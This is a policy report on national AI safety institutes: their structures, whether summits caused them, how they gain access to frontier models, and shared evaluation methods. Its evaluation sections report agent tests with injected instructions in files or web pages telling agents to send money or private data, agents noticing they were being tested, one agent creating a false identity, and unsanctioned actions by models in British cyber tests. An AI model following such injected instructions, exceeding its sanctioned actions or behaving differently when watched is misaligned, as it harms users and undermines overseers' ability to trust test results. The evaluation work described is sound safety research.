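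France gained a body with experienced staff almost at once and avoided much of the duplication that critics complained about elsewhere. The body's cybersecurity specialists already know how to handle secrets, and its measurement experts know how to make a test repeatable. But each member has its own chief, budget and older duties, so the cybersecurity agency may have to delay its share of the AI work when it faces a major attack. A grouping also has trouble hiring people for jobs that don't clearly belong to any member, such as testing whether a model will resist shutdown.

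India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. It chose a central hub that works with universities and other research organisations, similar to Canada's use of academics. This design suits a large country with many languages because different partners can work on different populations. But if the hub has few experts of its own, India may end up with a collection of research projects and no one able to assess a new model quickly.

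When it announced a cooperation agreement with Canada, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said Australia planned to open its institute in the first half of 2026. The two governments intended their institutes to share information on risks and evaluation methods and to conduct joint research. Because Australia is joining late, it can borrow tests, reporting formats and job descriptions from established institutes, and its staff can learn from British and Canadian mistakes. Schwab and colleagues include the Australian institute in their July 2026 count, along with a German one that they classify as a dedicated AI body, the same category as the British and Canadian institutes.

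The table compares the national institutes. Funding figures are incomplete and mostly old, and they cover different periods and activities, so they are a poor guide to how much testing each country can do.

| Country | Start | Host and form | Funding and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023, from a taskforce announced in April | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About £100 million until 2030; dozens of researchers (2024) |
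| Japan | February 2024 | Coordinating office at the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Budget unclear in 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Existing centre at Nanyang Technological University | About $37 million in 2022, before it became the institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry ministry, with the National Research Council and CIFAR | C$50 million in 2024, including C$27 million for CIFAR; C$50 million for expansion planned in 2026 |
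| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – |
| France | January 2025 | Grouping of existing agencies | Budget of the earlier evaluation centre unclear in 2024 |
| India | January 2025 | Hub with academic and research partners | – |
| Australia | Planned for the first half of 2026 | National government institute | – |
| Germany | Named in official documents by July 2026 | Dedicated AI body | – |

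The best form for an institute depends on what the government wants it to do. A government that expects developers to share unreleased models needs employees who can keep secrets and work to a deadline, which favours a ministry or a state laboratory. One that mainly wants to understand how foreign models behave in its own languages could reasonably start with a university. Canada's experience suggests that a government can begin with grants and add its own testers later. Going the other way is probably harder, because an institute that has lost its specialists cannot easily replace them.

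### Kenya and Switzerland

Membership in the Network does not reliably show which countries have an institute. Kenya is a member, according to Schwab and colleagues, but they found no Kenyan evaluation body. They list Switzerland as having one, but Switzerland was not a founding member of the Network. Neither country had signed the Seoul Declaration, which proposed the Network.

Kenya can take part because governments join the Network, and a ministry can send an official to a meeting without having a laboratory. Of the three functions, Kenya has begun with cooperation, which may be a sensible use of limited money. Its officials can learn how others test models and press for work on African languages, and they may later find it easier to set up an institute. For now, Kenya would have to find testers elsewhere, perhaps in universities or partner governments.

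The Kenyan bill would not necessarily fill this gap. It would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner and have a regulator accredit people to audit AI systems. These are regulatory tasks, and a commissioner could demand evidence from a company without having anyone able to judge it. The bill was before a parliamentary committee when Schwab and colleagues finished their research, so lawmakers could still add a technical unit.

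Switzerland is harder to interpret because Schwab and colleagues list its body among the named safety and evaluation institutes but also report that the country has no provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI. They found only one relevant Swiss instrument. Both findings can be true if the government has named an institute without directing it, or anyone else, to test general-purpose models. The Geneva summit is an obvious occasion for the Swiss government to decide what the body is for.

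## Whether the summits caused the institutes

British ministers have taken credit for the spread of AI safety institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan said other nations had "followed this call to arms" after she announced the first institute, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said numerous countries had "followed suit", according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. A month later, Mohanty and Bharadwaj reported in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that people had begun calling this the "Bletchley effect".

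The claim that the summits caused the institutes can mean three things. The weakest is that most institutes came after the first summit, which is true. A stronger version is that the summits made governments act sooner or affected what they built, and there is decent evidence for this, especially in the host countries. The strongest is that the institutes would not exist without the summits. The evidence for that is weak, and in Britain's case it is probably false.

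Araujo and colleagues considered it beyond the scope of their paper to explain why the institutes emerged, but they wrote that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes. That process included months of work before any foreign delegation arrived, so their claim is about more than the summit itself.

### The argument and the dates

The argument for influence is that governments had no such bodies before November 2023, and that the Bletchley summit introduced them to the idea and made it respectable. On this account, governments that attended then built institutes because of the summit, not for reasons they already had.

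The British case does not support the claim that the summits caused the institutes. The institute was the existing Frontier AI Taskforce put on a "permanent footing", with the same chair and advisory board, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The law firm White & Case dates the announcement to 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. The summit may well have hurried the government into making the taskforce permanent. But the same official interest in frontier AI plausibly produced both the taskforce and the summit, in which case neither caused the other.

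The origins of two other bodies also predate the summits. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, which later became the country's safety institute, to June 2022. Araujo and colleagues trace the EU's AI Office to plans from 2021.

Some accounts credit the Bletchley summit with too much. Kore and Dhawan write in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the Bletchley Declaration formalised the concept, but the declaration mentions only "relevant public sector capability". Indiplomacy, drawing on the French foreign ministry, dates the Network to Bletchley, which is a year too early.

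The British government may not have wanted many national institutes. According to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), some British officials had hoped that other countries would strengthen the British taskforce, which would test models from around the world before their release. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, instead announced a separate American institute at the summit. Other governments welcomed Britain's new institute but did not promise to create their own. Singapore agreed to work with it through an existing agency, Canada mentioned the AI institutes it already had, and the German government said it was "interestedly taking notice".

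Several institutes soon followed the summits. Japan had one by February 2024, and Canada budgeted for one that April. By November 2025, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven national institutes besides the British one. This timing is consistent with the summits having caused the institutes, but governments' motives are harder to establish.

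### The four hosts

The best evidence that summits affected timing comes from the countries that hosted them.

| Host | Its summit | Institute announced | Distance from its summit | What it already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | 26 October 2023 | 6 days before | A taskforce, since April 2023 |
| South Korea | 21–22 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | Opening day | An April 2024 plan that included AI safety |
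| France | 10–11 February 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 10 days before | An evaluation centre, since July 2024 |
| India | February 2026 | 30 January 2025 | About a year before | A national AI programme with a safety component |

Three of the four governments announced an institute within ten days of their own summit, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, ministers can choose when to announce something they decided on months earlier, and a summit guarantees an audience. Before the New Delhi summit, Leicht wrote that a summit which goes as expected is a platform for announcements.

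The summit may also have affected South Korea's decision. President Yoon Suk Yeol first announced the plan in his opening speech, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. A presidential official told the newspaper that the government was still discussing where to put the institute. The science minister named the host laboratory at a briefing after the next day's ministerial session, as reported in Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*. The official may have been withholding a decision already made, but the government seems to have settled the question because ministers from other countries were visiting. However, the same official traced the institute to an April 2024 industrial plan, which listed AI safety among the tasks that would make South Korea one of the top three AI countries. The government probably would have funded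 some safety research without the summit, though perhaps not a national institute that year.

French public bodies had been working together on evaluation for more than a year, according to an interview in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. The government therefore had less to decide and could easily group them into an institute before a deadline. So the summit explains the institute's date, and perhaps its national label, better than it explains the evaluation work.

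India announced its institute a year before the New Delhi summit but only eleven days before the Paris summit, which it co-hosted, so the timing is ambiguous. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had argued the previous June that an institute would keep India involved in international talks on AI safety, including the summit in France. Officials gave other reasons. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes an institute for research based on Indian data and suited to India's languages and cultures, and doesn't mention a summit. The minister announced the institute along with access to more than 18,000 graphics processors and a call for Indian-made models. He also said Indian servers would soon host the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to PTC News' *India plans to create its own AI model* (2025). DeepSeek's success explains the timing about as well as the Paris summit does.

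Summits also set deadlines for countries that were not hosting. In *AISI 海外出張報告* (2024), a Cabinet Office report on their trip to the Seoul meeting, Japanese officials reported that they had shown other countries the potential of their new institute but could not yet discuss specifics. They concluded that they needed to settle its work programme before an expert meeting in the United States and the Paris summit. This is direct evidence that a summit put pressure on an institute's agenda, though the institute already existed. The Network's first meeting, on 21 November 2024, may have had a similar effect on Canada and South Korea, which both opened their institutes that month.

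### Countries that attended and built late or not at all

Attending a summit does not guarantee that a country will create an institute. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Chile joined the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024; copy in "The World and Japan" Database). None of the five was among the jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found an evaluation body in July 2026. Kore and Dhawan report that Brazil used the Paris summit to announce an institute for environmental applications, so even an announcement at a summit may not produce a testing body within seventeen months.

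Membership of the smaller group is a much better predictor. Of the ten countries that joined the Bletchley testing statement and the Seoul Declaration, all but Italy have since announced or named an institute. But most of these countries had the money and experts to build institutes anyway, and those same resources probably got them invited. India and Switzerland also named institutes without belonging to the group.

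Advocates in Australia treated the Seoul Declaration as a promise to found an institute. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (April 2025) argued that Australia was the only signatory yet to meet its commitments. This is doubtful, because the declaration did not oblige anyone to found an institute, and Germany and Italy had also signed. Neither country is listed as a founding member of the Network in the mission statement reproduced in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), and neither is in Opinio Juris' later count. If the EU's AI Office meets the commitment for both countries, then the commitment was not about national institutes.

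The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025, eighteen months after the Seoul summit. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton gave public safety and confidence in AI as their reasons. They mentioned the Network as a partner but did not mention a summit. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) describes the institute as fulfilling a promise the Labor Party made before the last election. Seoul may still have had an indirect effect, because campaigners were citing the summit's declaration shortly before that election, but showing that the campaigners changed the party's position would require evidence from inside the party.

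The Australian case seems to be about the closest anyone has come to checking whether governments kept their summit promises. Researchers have scored companies' Seoul commitments in detail, but there appears to be no comparable audit of governments. Such an audit would be difficult because the texts were so loose that a government could comply by continuing what it was already doing.

### Rival explanations

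Dates can rule out causes that came too late. The Seoul summit cannot explain Canada's C$50 million, because the government had already committed the money when its representative cited it there, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Les prouesses technologiques de la Corée du Sud en lumière*. Governments announced most of the institutes between 2023 and 2025, so the release of models with strong hacking abilities in 2026 cannot explain those. The models could help explain why Canada expanded its testing in 2026. They are less likely to explain the origin of Germany's institute, because soon after the Paris summit Kore and Dhawan already listed Germany among the countries where institutes were emerging.

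Dates are much less useful for choosing among causes that were all present by the end of 2023, such as the spread of chatbots. Mohanty and Bharadwaj write that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 spurred policymakers to address AI's risks, and the British taskforce followed five months later. The spread of chatbots explains why so many governments became interested at once, but not why some built institutes and others did not, since people were using chatbots in Brazil and Italy too. It also doesn't explain why so many governments chose a small technical body without enforcement powers.

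Imitation better explains why the institutes share a common form. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon praised the British and American institutes immediately before announcing his own, which he called a "node of the global network". In France, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) argued in January that the country had fallen behind Britain and the United States and should open an evaluation centre that year. On a close reading, even Donelan and Sunak were claiming that other countries had copied the British institute, not that the summit had persuaded them.

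Researchers who study how policies spread between countries usually distinguish between learning from another country's results, competing with it, copying it for reputation, and giving in to pressure. Learning is unlikely to explain the earliest institutes. The United States announced its institute in the same week that Britain launched its own, and Japan's followed three months later, when there were still few results to learn from. Reputation and competition are more plausible explanations. Japanese officials' first finding from Seoul was that they had made their country's presence felt, and the writer in The Strategist wanted an institute to give Australia "a seat at the table". However, Kenya got a seat in the Network without an institute, so countries did not always need to build one to be included.

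Copying is hard to separate from the summits because much of it took place there. The summits also brought governments together with outside experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, reported that its staff had helped sketch out the idea of an institute for the British government before Bletchley. Japanese officials listed Carnegie among those they met in Seoul, along with Anthropic, Microsoft and several governments. Carnegie has an interest in appearing influential, but its account suggests that experts could have spread the idea without a summit. Governments also had other forums, such as the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI, which Japan had led in 2023.

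EU law explains the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, and may have given France and Germany a reason to build expertise. It explains little about the institutes in Japan, Singapore or Canada. In India, an institute may even have appealed as a way to limit regulation, since Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that national testing capacity could help "counteract burdensome regulation".

Official statements better support industrial policy as an explanation, particularly in Asia. South Korea's government included its institute in a strategy to reach the global top three in AI by 2027, according to MLex's *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024). India announced its institute in a package with chips and home-grown models. Industrial policy explains why finance ministries agreed to pay. But a government that only wanted a larger AI industry could have spent the money on more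 chips, so it needed another reason to include a safety institute.

These causes most likely worked together. Chatbots made governments worry, Britain and the United States provided a model to copy, and the summits gave other governments an occasion and a date for acting. The summits probably matter less now, given that Australia went ahead with its institute after the Paris summit had moved away from safety.

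### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful documents would be budget requests and cabinet papers from before each summit. If Japanese officials had asked for a testing body before they received the British invitation, the summit could at most have sped up its creation. If the first request cited Bletchley, the case that the summit influenced the decision would be much stronger. Interviews with the officials who drafted these requests would also help, if they were asked what they would have done without the summit and not only whether it mattered.

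Another informative comparison is between the ten countries that joined the leaders' declaration at Seoul and similar countries, such as the Netherlands and Spain, that joined only the ministerial statement. If the second group built institutes as often as the first, then joining the declaration made little difference.

The next hosts offer a cleaner test because researchers can record which institutions each country has before its summit. Switzerland already had a named body in July 2026, a year before its summit in Geneva. The United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028, had none. An Emirati institute announced in the weeks before that summit would strengthen the case that hosting affects when countries found institutes. If Saudi Arabia, which is not a host, founded one at about the same time, regional competition would be the better explanation.

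## How an institute gets access to a model

A new institute has no automatic access to the models it was founded to test. Most frontier developers keep their models on their own servers, and none of the summit texts requires them to give a foreign government access. A developer may agree to share a model before release, or a law may require it to. Otherwise, the institute can buy access like any other customer or, if the model is open-weight, download it.

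| Route | What the institute can test | How early | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the developer agrees to share, which may include unfinished versions and the safeguards themselves | Before release | The developer, or the government of its home country |
| Legal right | Whatever the law lists | Depends on the law; easiest to enforce once the model is on sale in the country | The legislature, though a developer can also stay out of the market |
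| Paid access | The finished product, with its safeguards on | From release in that country | The developer, or its home government through export controls |
| Open weights | The model itself, with or without safeguards | From the day the developer publishes the weights | No one, for copies already downloaded |

### What each route allows

Britain relies on voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters on 3 August 2026 that the AI Security Institute had access before deployment to almost every frontier model from Western companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The arrangement dates from around the institute's founding. In November 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published the results of a test it had run with its American counterpart on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release.

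This kind of access can include much more than an early look at the product. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations closed to the public, and early safeguards to attack. Anthropic then changed its defences in response to what they found. Testers can still find the same weaknesses after release, but by then other people can also find them.

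Developers can also let an institute test a model with its safeguards off. The safeguards were off in the British institute's cyber tests that led to the 19 unsanctioned actions, and the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. Ticong reports that 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. An ordinary customer running the same tests might have learned mainly how often the model refuses.

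Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version on general sale, blocks some cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows for vetted researchers. A government that buys access to Fable 5.1 can test how well the blocking works, but it can't easily find out what the model would do for someone who got past it.

A legal right to demand access would make an institute less dependent on goodwill. The EU has such a right under its AI Act. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain would need legislation to create one. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation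 if the voluntary system was no longer enough to protect the public.

Such a law would be of limited help. A country has most leverage over a company that wants to sell there, but Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so Parliament had no British launch to make conditional on a test. A British law also could not cancel an instruction from the US government, and an American company facing conflicting demands would probably obey its own government. Britain would have more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, an advantage few other middle powers share.

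### Washington's role in new releases, June and July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, American developers decided who could use their most powerful models. Anthropic shared its Mythos models with selected partners through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. In June, President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the order described developers' participation as voluntary.

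The government's other actions that month gave companies less choice. It barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 days after Anthropic unveiled them, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration, about twenty at first, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Fable 5 returned around the start of July. In the meantime, a foreign institute with a paid account would have lost access along with every other customer.

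On 17 July CNBC reported that these were no longer one-off interventions (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the latest models. One source said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. Another said "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse for fixing software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access.

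A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement in June that it was limiting a release at the government's request. The evidence for a permanent approval system is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources and much of the later coverage, such as Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), repeats CNBC's reporting. Even companies trying to join the scheme seem to have struggled to understand it, judging by the headline of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

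The July reports were mainly about corporate customers. Foreign government testers seemed to be in a better position, since the British institute had been able to test Mythos 5 while Anthropic restricted it to selected American organisations.

### Britain loses early access and regains it

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the British institute access. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later, and Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that it had never happened with an Anthropic model before. The newspaper also reported that comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

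Anthropic did not explain the decision. It had announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. It had also recently paused some external cyber evaluations because of the unsanctioned actions in the British tests. This might have been a reason to hold the model back, though nobody involved has said so. The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

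A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so there is little doubt that the White House made the request, though it is less clear when. If the request explains the treatment of Mythos 5.1, officials must have made it, or made their wishes known, more than three weeks before the request became public.

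The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were protected before partners received the models. That would justify a delay. But if the American review ends on the day of release, British testers get the model when everyone else does, and the delay has the same effect as a ban. The second reason was "because they're American companies", which would apply to every future model. The official also said it was already policy for the United States to review all new frontier models first. The British test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that only if American reviewers had already finished with the model.

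Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked these launches to the White House's request. The subheading called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But neither company had confirmed that the new models went untested, and Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. OpenAI declined to comment, and there is no public evidence that it withheld any particular model.

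On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that the British institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by Narayan (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). The administration gave no public reason, and neither it nor the two companies had responded to Reuters by the time the agency reported the story (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Developers still had no obligation to share models with Britain, but Reuters reported that they could now do so without running afoul of the administration.

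Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The disruption lasted at least 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Neither Butcher nor Reuters reported whether the institute then received that model.

Before the reversal, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He thought Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious". The reversal counts against the strongest version of his prediction, but the White House cut off access with a request, apparently without needing a new law, and could do so again.

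Britain was also unusually well placed to regain access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers its institute more capable overall than the American one, so developers and the US government both lose useful testing when it has no access. A newer institute in Australia or India has less to offer in return for access.

### Agreements outside Britain

Narayan told Reuters in August that Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to almost all Western frontier models before deployment. He had an obvious interest in presenting Britain as exceptional. Another government could have an agreement with a single developer, or one that covers shared research and meetings but no unreleased models, without contradicting him.

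The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, shows how slow access can be for a public body without a standing arrangement. It began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks with Anthropic, by which time the company had released Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that ENISA still lacked the newer model. (The EU's legal powers over models belong to a different body, the AI Office.)

Some institutes could start with domestic developers, such as Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France or Naver in South Korea, all of which promised in Seoul to share sensitive safety details with their home governments. Domestic companies have good reasons to cooperate, and no foreign government is involved. But Canadian officials could not have learned what Mythos 5 could do by testing Cohere's models.

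When a government announces an agreement with a developer, the important details are whether it covers models before release, whether testers can turn off the safeguards, and whether they can publish what they find. How long the agreement lasts matters less if either side can leave at will. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants and has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but its existing agreement with Anthropic did not get it access to Mythos 5.1.

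### Open weights and the months in between

Open-weight models reduce this dependence. Once a government has downloaded one, neither the developer nor the US government can revoke access, and its testers can remove the safeguards themselves. However, these models are somewhat weaker than frontier models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

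To estimate the lag, the institute gave open and closed models the same tests, paired each open model with an older closed one that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. The first set had 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen needed only a technical background, while eight were meant for people with ten or more years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

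The other, harder tests required a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of cyber capability. The estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and others can be further behind.

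The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders. But its researchers did not try to get the most out of the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated what those models can do. They tested only cyber skills, and the gap could be quite different for biology or persuasion.

A bigger problem is that the estimate covers only how long open models took to match closed models from late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen. It warned that its results do not predict whether future open models will match them. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2, released two months later, typically stalled around step 11.

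The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 that July. CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with the American models Fable and GPT-5.6 and had beaten them on at least one benchmark. The British and American institutes tested it together and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. A government that judged the gap from general benchmarks could badly underestimate what closed models can do in an attack.

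During the months in between, a government with only open models cannot measure the most dangerous abilities already in use elsewhere. Its adversaries might be able to, by stealing the closed models. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from doing so. Testing open models also reveals very little about a closed product's safeguards, or about how its agents behave when given real tools. The seventeen unsanctioned actions involving Mythos 5 were discovered because testers had access to that model.

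The British institute describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. A country without that access benefits much less from the lag. Its officials can read what Britain publishes and start fixing their systems, but they have to trust someone else's account of the threat until an open model has similar abilities.

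Open models are still a good place for a new institute to begin. They let its staff practise building tests and study how a model works inside, which is difficult through a developer's interface. They are also cheap. The British institute estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. Where citizens and companies mostly use open models, these are also among the models their government most needs to test.

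## Shared tests and agreements between institutes

An institute with a model to test also needs a test that gives meaningful results. Members of the Network have worked on this together, most visibly in two joint exercises in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise that tested models' safeguards in ten languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The participants cared more about methods than about ranking models, so both papers openly describe what went wrong.

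### How an evaluation works

Members of the Network agree that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design a test, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the agent exercise, for example, one question was whether an agent would help someone commit fraud. Some evaluators also write a risk model, which explains how the thing they measure could lead to harm. A risk model for fraud might trace the steps from a criminal's request to a victim losing money, and show which steps an agent could make easier. The members have not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a risk model.

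The evaluators then write tasks or borrow them from a public benchmark. Borrowing saves time and makes results easier to compare, but borrowed tasks often need adapting. Seah and colleagues found few public tests for agents, so they reworked some chatbot tests, turning questions about how to do something harmful into instructions to do it. They also used simulated tools, so an agent could attempt a transfer without moving real money.

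In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and a safe agent would refuse. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. A test needs innocent tasks because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

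Evaluators then set up the agent by choosing which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and how many tokens (short pieces of text) it can use. Their choices depend on whether they want to know what the model can do at its best or how it behaves in ordinary use. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the model's best performance is usually more relevant, because a real attacker would keep adjusting the set-up until it worked. Evaluators call the search for this best performance "capability elicitation".

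In the hacking part of the agent exercise, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested how much the set-up affects results. They gave two open models 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle, and the testers varied one setting at a time. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling its limit to 5 million tokens barely helped. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

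The choice of benchmark mattered most, because Cybench was much harder than Intercode. If a government compares two models' scores on different benchmarks, the gap may mainly reflect the difference between the benchmarks. The finding about tokens may not apply to stronger models, which could make better use of a larger token budget.

Scoring is easy for hacking puzzles, since the agent either finds the hidden answer or doesn't. It is harder for written answers and long sequences of actions. Evaluators often use a second language model as a judge, which is cheap enough to use on thousands of answers. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes automated evaluations as repeatable tests that score each item "without direct human judgement". People are slower but notice things that a judge model misses. Both exercises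 used judge models and people, and treated the human verdict as correct in order to measure how reliable the judge models were.

Finally, the evaluators have to work out whether the score is meaningful, since it could partly reflect chance. The agent exercise had 156 tasks in each language, so a gap of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks. If an agent passes 40% of the 156 tasks, the margin of error from the small sample alone is roughly eight points either way. Repeating a test helps because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On Intercode, one model had mixed results on 57% of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts but not on others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

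Evaluators also need to read transcripts of what the agent did, because a fault in the test can cause a bad score. One simulated tool for searching GitHub, a website for sharing code, rejected commands that work on the real site, so agents that used them failed. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English, including one in which an agent created a false identity while advising the user to do such things only for legitimate purposes. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so its good score is weaker evidence of safety.

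### Safeguards in ten languages

The same nine members took part in both exercises: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Neither paper lists the United States, the Network's tenth member, as a participant, although the hacking tests used software from its institute.

| | Language exercise | Agents: fraud and leaks | Agents: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
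| Lead | Singapore | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Who ran the models | Singapore; Japan and Australia also tested one language each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both open-weight | A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed | Two open models, both unnamed |
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Not a language test |
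| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 per language | 119 puzzles |
| Scoring | One judge model and human annotators | Two judge models and human annotators | Share of attempts that succeeded, plus transcripts |
| Average result | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed | Depended mostly on the benchmark |
| Cases where judge and humans disagreed | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other, depending on language | – |

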